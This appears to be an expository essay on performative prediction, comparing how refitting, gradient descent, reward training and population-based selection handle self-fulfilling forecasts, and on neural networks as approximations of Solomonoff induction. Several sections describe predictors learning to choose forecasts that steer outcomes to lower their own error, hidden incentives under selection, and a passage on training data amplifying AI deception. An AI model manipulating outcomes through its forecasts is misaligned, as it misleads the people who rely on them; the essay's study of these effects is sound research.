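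On CONTRARY, a learner that averages all past outcomes forecasts 0.9, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. Its forecasts approach one half, as M's do, although one half is not a self-consistent forecast for CONTRARY.

The other way is to move the forecast only part of the way towards r(p) in each round. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove that sufficiently small steps converge to a self-consistent forecast from any nearby start if the slope of r at that forecast is below 1. Full refitting also needs the slope to be above −1. Suppose the drivers react steeply but without a jump, so that r has a slope of −3 around one half. Each full refit then triples the forecast's distance from one half, whereas moving a tenth of the way towards r(p) shrinks that distance by 40%.

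### Stable forecasts and forecasts with the least loss

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces, so refitting on that data returns the same model. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a strictly proper score, a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. Heitzig points out that such a forecast is also the correct public prediction described in the 1954 proofs.

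An error-minimising predictor announces the performatively optimal forecast, which is the one with the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with two kinds of biased coin. For the first kind, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where ε is the influence of the forecast. For the second kind, heads and tails are swapped. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

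With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable forecast for the first kind is 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 0.83, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the sensitivity is low, and they describe the stable point as having nearly minimal loss. In DRIFT, the sensitivity is not low enough to keep the two close. The theorem allows a gap of up to 0.6, and the actual gap is 0.5, the largest possible when the stable forecast is one half. Refitting converges to the forecast with the highest expected squared error. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since they prove that the expected loss can be hill-shaped even when refitting converges.

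Retraining also may not find a stable forecast, or return to it after a disturbance. In the smooth bank run from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct and therefore stable. The slope of the reaction at these forecasts is 0.4, 1.23 and 0.64 respectively, so a learner that starts at 0.61 moves up towards 0.9, and one that starts at 0.59 moves down towards 0.1. Neither reaches the forecast of 1, which minimises expected error.

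### The two gradients

Neural networks and many other models learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. One change to how the outcome enters the gradient calculation turns the retrained learner into an error minimiser.

If q is the probability of the event, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Suppose the learner announces p, so that q = r(p), but the gradient treats q as a fixed number. The slope of the loss is then

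2(p − r(p)),

and each step moves p towards r(p). If the gradient also takes into account that q changes with p, the slope is

2(p − r(p)) + r′(p)(1 − 2p).

The second term measures how a change in the forecast makes the event more or less certain. At p = 0.6 in DRIFT, the first formula gives 0.08, so the learner lowers its forecast towards 0.5. The second formula gives 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04, so the learner raises its forecast and ends up at 1. If it starts anywhere below 0.5, it ends up at 0.

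A *stop-gradient* is an instruction that makes software treat a quantity as constant when computing a gradient. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect without an explicit instruction. The learner announces p, the event happens or doesn't, and the training program receives a 1 or a 0. The record contains no formula for how the outcome depended on p, so the gradient can't include that dependence. Treutlein and Hudson show that, on average, such updates follow the first formula.

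Some other common training methods would instead produce an error-minimising predictor. For example, a learner could try forecasts at random, keep a table of the average score that followed each one, and announce the forecast with the best average. The table would record the expected error at each p, including the effect of the forecast on the outcome. *Policy gradients*, which make a randomly tried output more likely when a good score follows it, would have the same result. The score and the outcomes could be identical in all these cases, so knowing that a system "trains on prediction error" is not enough to determine what it will announce.

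Following the second gradient doesn't always lead to the forecast with the least error. In RUN, r(p) is constant except for a jump at one half, so r′(p) is zero almost everywhere and the two formulas agree. A learner at 0.3 stays there under both, although 0.99 has a far lower error, because small steps from 0.3 don't cross the threshold and so don't reach the region where the error is lower.

Error minimisers can forecast honestly when they share influence over the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market whose public forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts, and prove that a trader with little weight does best with a nearly accurate forecast. In DRIFT, a single error minimiser would announce 0 or 1, but if the public forecast is the plain average of two traders' forecasts, each does best to be honest if the other is. When one announces 0.5 and the other announces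 p, the event has probability 0.35 + 0.3p. The second trader's expected squared error is then 0.35 − 0.4p + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.5, where the event's probability is also 0.5.

### Selection among trained models

Developers often train several models and keep the best. If each model's forecasts affected its own outcomes, this can favour low-error forecasts even when every model learns with the outcome held fixed. In DRIFT, a model that still forecasts 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.218, while one that has reached 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. Selection therefore favours the models furthest from 0.5, even though training pulls every model towards it.

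| Method | DRIFT | RUN | CONTRARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refitting | 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.99, depending on the start | flips between 0 and 1 |
| Small steps, outcome held fixed | 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.99, depending on the start | hovers around 0.5 |
| Small steps, gradient through r | 0 or 1 | 0.3 or 0.99, depending on the start | hovers around 0.5 |
| Selection by each model's own squared error | 0 or 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

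The last row assumes that selection acts alone, on models that cover every possible forecast.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this effect in experiments simple enough to leave little doubt about the cause. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each in the current step is zero. But if its prediction for one exceeds 0.5, the other has no variance in the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next step easier. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts this extra error to reduce later error.

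Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. After a set number of steps, the method replaces the worst 20% of learners, judged by their loss on the last step, with copies of the best 20%, then varies the learning rates at random. Large populations often failed the test, especially when the intervals between replacements were short, although the loss and the learners' own updates were the same as before.

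In their second experiment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0, and always defecting averages −0.5. The agents learned only from the current reward, so they should have defected. Without selection they did, but with population-based training many cooperated.

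One explanation for the cooperation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than learning does. But some populations cooperated even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspected a second cause: an agent whose current policy is to cooperate probably also cooperated on its previous move, and so has a higher reward. They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer method that only lengthened the period produced cooperation when the interval was longer than one step, but not otherwise.

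To isolate the correlation, one experiment used Q-learning without selection. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. This failure required a particular starting memory, without which every agent learned to defect. The results still show that a method that uses only the present reward can act as if it planned ahead, because its own behaviour determines which situations it learns from.

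A third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users became more loyal when they saw what interested them. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials in which learners were selected for accuracy with 20 trials without selection, using 20 learners in each trial. Selection made the predictions improve faster, and the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. This extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

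The simulated users were designed to change, so this experiment provides no evidence of how readily real users change. The experiment also needed a fairly even initial audience whose composition changed faster than its interests. Population-based training copies the learners' parameters directly, which gives selection more power than it has when developers only tune a few settings.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next. This brought the results of both small tests close to those without selection, and none of the Q-learning agents still mostly cooperated. It didn't help in the news simulation. It wouldn't help in RUN either, because a forecast there affects the outcome used to score it, and rotating the learners can't separate the two.

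### The debate about Predict-O-Matic

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Demski imagines a company whose machine will answer everybody's questions about the future. An intern objects that the machine could often give several valid predictions, each leading to a different future, and must choose between them. The founder suggests choosing at random. The intern replies that chance would then decide whether companies and nations rise or fall, and proposes teaching the machine human values. The founder refuses, arguing that nobody would trust a predictor that selects futures, even if each answer was honest.

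John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that Predict-O-Matic would look for self-fulfilling answers. A stock analyst might check whether a column would still be right after publication, but a program that only turns data into forecasts doesn't take that extra step. Such a program may have data about a box called Predict-O-Matic, but it treats the box like any other object. Maxwell also argued that the program can't take its answer into account before working it out, since that would require time travel.

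Demski answered in the comments that the machine may be able to estimate its own prediction well, even if not exactly. He added that self-fulfilling forecasts can also emerge without a search. For example, if someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer, their behaviour becomes more regular. The machine then learns the regularities that worked best as suggestions, which makes the behaviour more regular still. Demski thought that the machine and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither performs alone.

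Lukas Finnveden thought the disagreement depended on how the training data are produced. If the data are fixed in advance, predictions can't affect them, and he agreed that Maxwell's picture is then roughly right. If the machine makes live predictions and learns from what follows, he expected training to favour models that find self-consistent answers. He called gradient descent a complicated case because it holds the data constant, but he was confident that a cruder method, which changes the model randomly in proportion to its errors, would favour such models.

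With probability forecasts in DRIFT, that cruder method would linger near 0 and 1, where errors are low, and quickly leave 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast. A forecast of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, so the method would keep changing it. A forecast of 1 has no error whenever the appeal succeeds, which happens 80% of the time. Finnveden's expectation does hold when the machine must name a definite outcome, because a prophecy that always fulfils itself never causes a change.

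Maxwell had offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong with his version, and a commenter called Bunthut won. In Bunthut's example, the machine has a crude belief that the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how carefully the owner protects them, which depends on the box's answer. The machine therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-consistent probability, because a worried owner keeps more records on paper and so uses more paperclips. The machine gives that number, which turns out to be correct, so its belief about the box is self-fulfilling. This requires neither detailed self-simulation nor a step that compares forecasts by their error.

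Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes an even simpler way to reach a self-consistent forecast. Operators who get a strange answer may ask the same question again, and by then the machine's data include its previous answer and people's response to it. If they keep asking until the answer stops changing, they have found a self-consistent forecast by accident. In DRIFT, this produces the same sequence as refitting, from 0.9 to 0.74 and on towards 0.5.

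### Whether training picks the easiest prophecy

The post *Predictors as Agents* makes a stronger claim about a model that learns to predict the video from a camera in an AI laboratory whose staff consult its predictions. The post argues that if the model is powerful enough, it will find the self-consistent predictions and output the one on which it scores best. Suppose Bob suspects Alice of plotting against him. A prediction that Alice will denounce him could lead him to spread rumours about her and so provoke the denunciation, while a prediction that she will support him could lead to a reconciliation. According to the post, the model will output whichever story is easier to predict.

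The author later concluded that this was wrong and added a correction at the top. Suppose the model generates story A 70% of the time and story B 30% of the time, and whichever story it announces comes true. The training data then contain 70% A and 30% B, which matches what the model already produces. Training improves its predictions of the details within each story but does not push it to change the proportions, even if B's details are much easier to predict.

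The two gradients differ here too. If p is the model's probability of B, then r(p) = p, so p − r(p) and the first gradient are both zero at every p. Suppose the details add 10 bits of log loss after A and 2 bits after B. A learner whose gradient included the effect of its announcements would move towards B, which reduces the loss by 8 bits, while one that takes its outcomes as given would stay at 30%. The retraction is correct about ordinary training, but the original claim would still hold for policy gradients or for selection among many models by their realised loss.

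The proportions can still move by chance. If the model refits its proportions to a finite batch of outcomes each time, one story eventually reaches 100% by chance and stays there. That story is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. These probabilities don't depend on which story is easier to predict, although the author expected any chance movement to favour A.

A comment by Vanessa Kosoy on John_Maxwell's post seems to support the opposite conclusion. Her predictor has to produce things like a future speech or film, which have too many possible versions to list with probabilities, and the most likely version may be very untypical. The sensible option is to announce a version drawn at random from the predictor's own distribution. Her comment is the source of the earlier example, in which an announcement of A comes true 99% of the time, an announcement of B always comes true,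 and a Bayesian learner ends up predicting B nearly every time.

The learner reaches the more predictable outcome without searching for it. Each time an announcement of A fails, B happens instead and the evidence for B grows, but an announcement of B never adds to the evidence for A. In the example behind the retraction, both stories always come true, so the proportions have no tendency to change. The two arguments are therefore compatible.

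The speed of the drift depends on how the learner uses old data. If it refits on each new round of many outcomes, A's share falls by 1% per round and halves in 69 rounds. Kosoy's learner weighs all its past data equally, so each new failure counts for less than the last. Its average share of A shrinks roughly as t^(−0.01), where t is the number of outcomes so far, and halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data. The theorem about where this learner ends up is correct, but the learner would take far longer than a human lifetime to get close.

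A leak can also lead to less predictable outcomes. If the example is changed so that an announcement of B comes true only 90% of the time and A happens otherwise, a predictor that always announced A would be wrong 1% of the time. But the learner is wrong 1.8% of the time, because its share of B tends to 1/11, where the leaks in both directions balance. DRIFT is a stronger case, since retraining leads to the least predictable outcome available.

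Noise nevertheless gives predictable outcomes an advantage in RUN. Suppose the learner refits after every batch of ten banks. While depositors are calm, each bank fails with probability 0.3, so the chance that five or more of the ten fail is about 15%. One such batch raises the next forecast to at least one half and starts a run. During a run each bank survives with probability 0.01, and the run ends only if at least six of the ten survive, which happens about once in five billion batches. The learner will therefore very probably be predicting bank failures within a few dozen batches, and it will keep predicting them because near-certain outcomes almost never produce a batch unusual enough to change its forecast. With batches of 100 banks, the chance of leaving the calm state falls to about one in 45,000 per batch.

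## Neural networks as approximations to ideal prediction

A bounded mixture has to run all its hypotheses every time it makes a forecast. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to do most of this computation in advance by training neural networks to give the same forecasts as such a mixture. They generated random programs, ran them, and gave the networks only the outputs. They trained each network to predict the next symbol at every step, adjusting its parameters to reduce log loss.

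The earlier example with two hypotheses shows why this should produce a mixture predictor. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9, and half from a fair coin. Of the sequences that begin with a 1, about 64% come from the first coin, so about 76% continue with another 1. The forecast with the lowest average loss on those sequences is therefore 0.76, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. A network with enough capacity and perfect training would match the mixture after every beginning. If the sequences come from random programs instead of the two coins, the network approximates a bounded mixture.

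### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote their programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number stored there, jumping and printing. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Few random programs print anything interesting, but favouring some instructions over others raised the yield of those that do by a factor of 137. This changes the programs' weights, but they prove that the resulting mixture is still universal under mild conditions and without the limits on time and length.

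The experiments used five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These included transformers, the type behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. The largest transformer had only six layers.

M cannot be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on its log loss. By dominance, M's log loss on a sequence is at most the length in bits of any program that prints the sequence. They used the length of a shortened version of the program that had generated it. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit. However, they call the limit loose, and it leaves out every other program that prints the same sequence, so a network could beat it and still be far from M.

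Another experiment in the same paper compared neural networks with an exact mixture predictor. The data came from random processes in which the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the number of bits that matter varies. The context tree weighting algorithm can compute the exact mixture over these processes. On 6,000 test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, the largest transformer matched the algorithm's loss and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that training on log loss can produce a mixture predictor when the mixture is simple enough.

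Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs did better. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the cause may be the transformers' positional encoding, since training included no positions beyond 256. M's regret bound, by contrast, holds at every length.

### What a low average loss can hide

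*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* calculates how much extra error a network can make by matching the mixture imperfectly. If the network's expected total log loss on its training distribution is η bits higher than the mixture's, then its total squared error, averaged over all the processes in proportion to their weights, is at most 0.69η higher. For a single process with weight w, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/w, which is more than 10,000 when η = 0.01 and w = 2⁻²⁰.

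The proof shows how so much error can barely change the average loss. If an opening occurs in only about one in a million training sequences, replacing the network's next 10,000 forecasts after it with 0.5 adds at most one bit of loss per forecast in those sequences. The average total loss therefore rises by at most 0.01 bits. But the altered network makes 10,000 useless forecasts in a row for any process that always begins with this opening.

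Training on more examples of a rare kind of process reduces the problem. If a fraction λ of the training sequences are of that kind, the extra error on them is of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the second term is only 0.1. But designers can do this only for kinds of process they have thought of.

Training data may not cover CONTRARY, where drivers always do the opposite of what the radio predicts. Suppose a network trains on 64 million sequences from the two coins and then forecasts traffic jams. On this road, the exact mixture's forecasts produce a record of only 0s, as in Putnam's construction. About 30 of the training sequences begin with 20 zeros, but probably none begins with 30, so after a month of broadcasts the network's forecasts would depend on how it extends patterns to data unlike any it has seen. It may do this well, because a run of 0s is a simple pattern,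 but unlike M, it has only a guarantee about its average loss.

### Language models and Solomonoff induction

A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that this training implicitly makes the network approximate Bayesian prediction. The theory is the same as for random programs, but the training data come from people, so nobody has written down the hypotheses or their weights.

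Young and Witbrock propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than other prediction methods. They cite proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, and evidence that randomly initialised networks contain smaller networks that would perform nearly as well if trained alone. This evidence suggests that training may find useful programs already present and give them more influence. But being able to represent every program is a much weaker property than weighting programs by their length. Young and Witbrock also report that trained transformers do well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on harder ones. They therefore consider a more modest hypothesis as well, that transformers behave like mixtures of simpler machines.

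In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to have proved a connection between language models and ideal prediction. A program can print a text x if it contains a trained model, a compressed version of x that the model can decode, and a few other numbers. As the model's loss falls, the compressed version gets shorter, so the program has more weight in M.

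This program would also have to contain the model's parameters, and a billion 16-bit parameters take 16 billion bits. Wan and Mei avoid this added length by building the parameters into the universal machine. As Sterkenburg pointed out, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M on a suitably designed machine, so their conclusion follows almost automatically from this step.

The argument about forecasts has a different gap. The programs it describes are only some of those that print x, so together they give only a lower bound on M(x). The forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and lower bounds on M(x1) and M(x) don't determine it. For instance, if M(x) is 0.4 and M(x1) is 0.1, M's forecast is 0.25, but lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.09 would give a forecast of 0.9.

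Wan and Mei also report that language models classify texts better when the worked examples in the prompt are ones where the model had little confidence in the right answer. This isn't strong evidence for their theory, since many other theories would also predict that difficult examples teach more than easy ones.

Model size also matters in practice. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report that large models compress data well, but standard compression programs do better once the model's size is included in the total. They trained smaller transformers on 165 GB of text, images and audio as raw bytes, and found that these models could do well on several types of data but generally transferred poorly to types missing from the training data. M can learn a type of data without prior training on it, and the regret bound limits its extra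 loss while it learns. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison with Solomonoff induction altogether.

### A preference for simplicity

Networks might share M's preference for simple hypotheses without approximating M in any other way. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examines small networks with random parameters. These networks compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function falls roughly as 2^(−complexity), with complexity measured by Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real-world data are also unusually simple, so a preference for simple functions suits such data.

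Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends combining a very flexible set of hypotheses with a mild preference for some of them, which he calls a soft inductive bias. M fits this description, but so do many other methods. Wilson says simple linear models can reproduce the puzzling successes of neural networks, which weakens the case for a special link between networks and M.

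In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg doubts that M helps to explain the work on random parameters. Every predictor favours simplicity in some sense, because a string to which it gives probability p has a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. If a predictor gives probability 1/2 to one particular jumble of a million bits, that jumble has a one-bit code and counts as extremely simple. The finding that networks favour strings that Lempel–Ziv can compress therefore identifies one useful assumption among many.

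This objection seems right for language models, since no one has said which universal machine they are supposed to approximate. It applies less to the experiments with random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues chose the data sources before training, and a network could have failed to match the mixture in the experiment with context tree weighting, as several of the smaller ones did.

### Training a network and running it

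Even if a network's forecasts matched M's perfectly, this would not show that the network calculates them as M does. Training a network and running it are separate computations, and M has no equivalent of training. Young and Witbrock state one hypothesis about training and another about running the trained network.

Gradient descent lowers the loss, so training does minimise error, at least on the data it uses. When the trained network runs, its parameters stay fixed, and it turns the text so far, called the *context*, into probabilities through a set series of calculations. These calculations needn't include any search for a low-error forecast.

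Training a network for low error doesn't rule out such a search either. The loss depends only on the network's probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss however they calculate them. A network could compare possible announcements by their effects after one rare opening and behave like an ordinary mixture everywhere else. By the argument about rare openings, this could raise the average loss by only a tiny amount. But the comparison would use some of the network's limited capacity and wouldn't lower the loss on data that cannot react to forecasts, so there is no particular reason to expect training on such data to produce it.

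For a language model, "forecast" can mean either the probability the network assigns to the next piece of text or a number it writes, such as "30%". *Pretraining*, the basic training on a collection of text, scores only the probabilities. Suppose nine newspapers out of ten put the chance of a bank failure at 30%, and the tenth puts it at 99%. A network with low loss will give these two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whether or not banks fail. If the tenth newspaper's editors print 99% because they know the forecast will start a bank run and so come true, the network will imitate an error minimiser a tenth of the time without comparing any errors itself.

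### When forecasts can affect the data

Pretraining on a fixed collection of text treats outcomes as given, so it does not reward a network for making its predictions come true. The retraining method that holds the outcome fixed when computing the gradient works the same way.

Once people use the network, its forecasts can affect what later appears in its context. Suppose a network closely matches the earlier mixture for RUN whose first forecast was 0.438. Many cities use copies of it to publish forecasts about their banks, and each copy has the local record of failures in its context. The parameters never change, but each city's forecasts move as the mixture's did, and in about 30% of the cities they settle near 0.99. If operators in one of those cities clear the context, the network's forecast returns to 0.438, which is low enough to end the run.

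Models can also have an influence through the training data for later models, which can contain text that earlier models wrote or that people wrote about them. Copying alone need not change how often a phrase appears in this data. If people use a phrase in 10% of their texts on a subject and a model uses it exactly as often, adding the model's texts to the next collection keeps the frequency at 10%.

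Selective reporting can make models deceive people more often, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI characters deceive someone in 10% of the texts about AI, and a model trained on these texts deceives people equally often when it plays an AI character. If people write three times as much about each deception as about an uneventful session, deceptions make up 25% of the new texts. If the next training collection is half new texts and half original ones, the next model deceives people 17.5% of the time. Repeating this process moves the rate towards 37%. Predictions about AI thus partly fulfil themselves, even though no model in the series chooses a prediction for its effects.

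Whether real models respond to such text in this way is an empirical question. A clean test would train otherwise identical models on collections that differ only in their text about AI, then compare the models' behaviour. Comparing two existing models from different developers usually can't isolate this cause, because they differ in too many other ways.

A network may also be able to predict its own output. Its number of layers limits how many calculations it can do in sequence, so it cannot run a full copy of itself within them. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention that transformers can sometimes use shortcuts, representing T steps of a simple machine in roughly log T layers, so a thousand steps might need only about ten layers. They also mention that transformers can write out intermediate reasoning, which gives them more steps in sequence. A network that writes down a draft forecast can read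 it before giving a final one. In DRIFT, if the network has learned how donors react, successive drafts would approach 0.5, as they do with refitting.

Accuracy in predicting its own answers wouldn't by itself show that a model has special access to its own workings, because another model might predict the same answers just as well from general knowledge. A fairer experiment would be to train a second model on many of the first model's answers, then have both predict the first model's answers to new questions. If the first model did better, that would suggest it uses information about itself that the second cannot learn from those answers.

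### Training by reward

Developers can train a language model further by rewarding the answers it writes. Suppose a model forecasting the bank failures in RUN at first answers "30%" in 99% of cases and "99%" in the rest, and is rewarded with one minus its squared error. If people hear the answers before the outcome, the average reward is 0.79 for "30%" and 0.99 for "99%". If each round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(average reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, the two answers are about equally likely after 23 rounds. After 46 rounds, the model answers "99%" in about 99% of cases.

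If developers apply the same reward to past weeks when depositors were calm, the average reward for "99%" is only 0.31, so training keeps the honest answer, as a search on a fixed record would. A reward that depends on outcomes the forecasts helped to produce makes the model favour forecasts whose effects lower their error.

### Scientist AI

The Scientist AI programme of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues aims to train a network to approximate Bayesian probabilities without giving it goals. The hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the data determine each such probability, at least when the network's answer cannot affect the event. Training can then target this probability without rewarding the network for what happens after people hear its answer. This makes the proposal closer to M than to a model that learns from the results of its published forecasts.

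Ordinary text prediction is not enough for this purpose. In the newspaper example, a network can accurately predict how often people write "99%" without itself estimating how often banks fail. A system for this purpose has to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, which can be very different from how likely someone is to make it.

Approximation is a more serious difficulty. A network can be close to the Bayesian ideal on average and still make large errors in rare situations, and questions about unprecedented dangers are rare almost by definition. Average closeness to the ideal also does not show whether the remaining errors are harmless or consistently push people towards a particular decision. Giving dangerous cases more weight in training would help, but only with the kinds of case the designers include.

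Questions whose answers affect the event cause a different problem, because more than one answer may be correct, as in RUN. The programme currently leaves the choice between them to audited human judgement. The set-valued forecasts described earlier would use a fixed rule instead.

A network without goals can also become part of a system that has them. As with M's table of announcements, a short program could use such a network to estimate how likely a bank is to fail after each announcement, and then publish the one with the lowest expected error.
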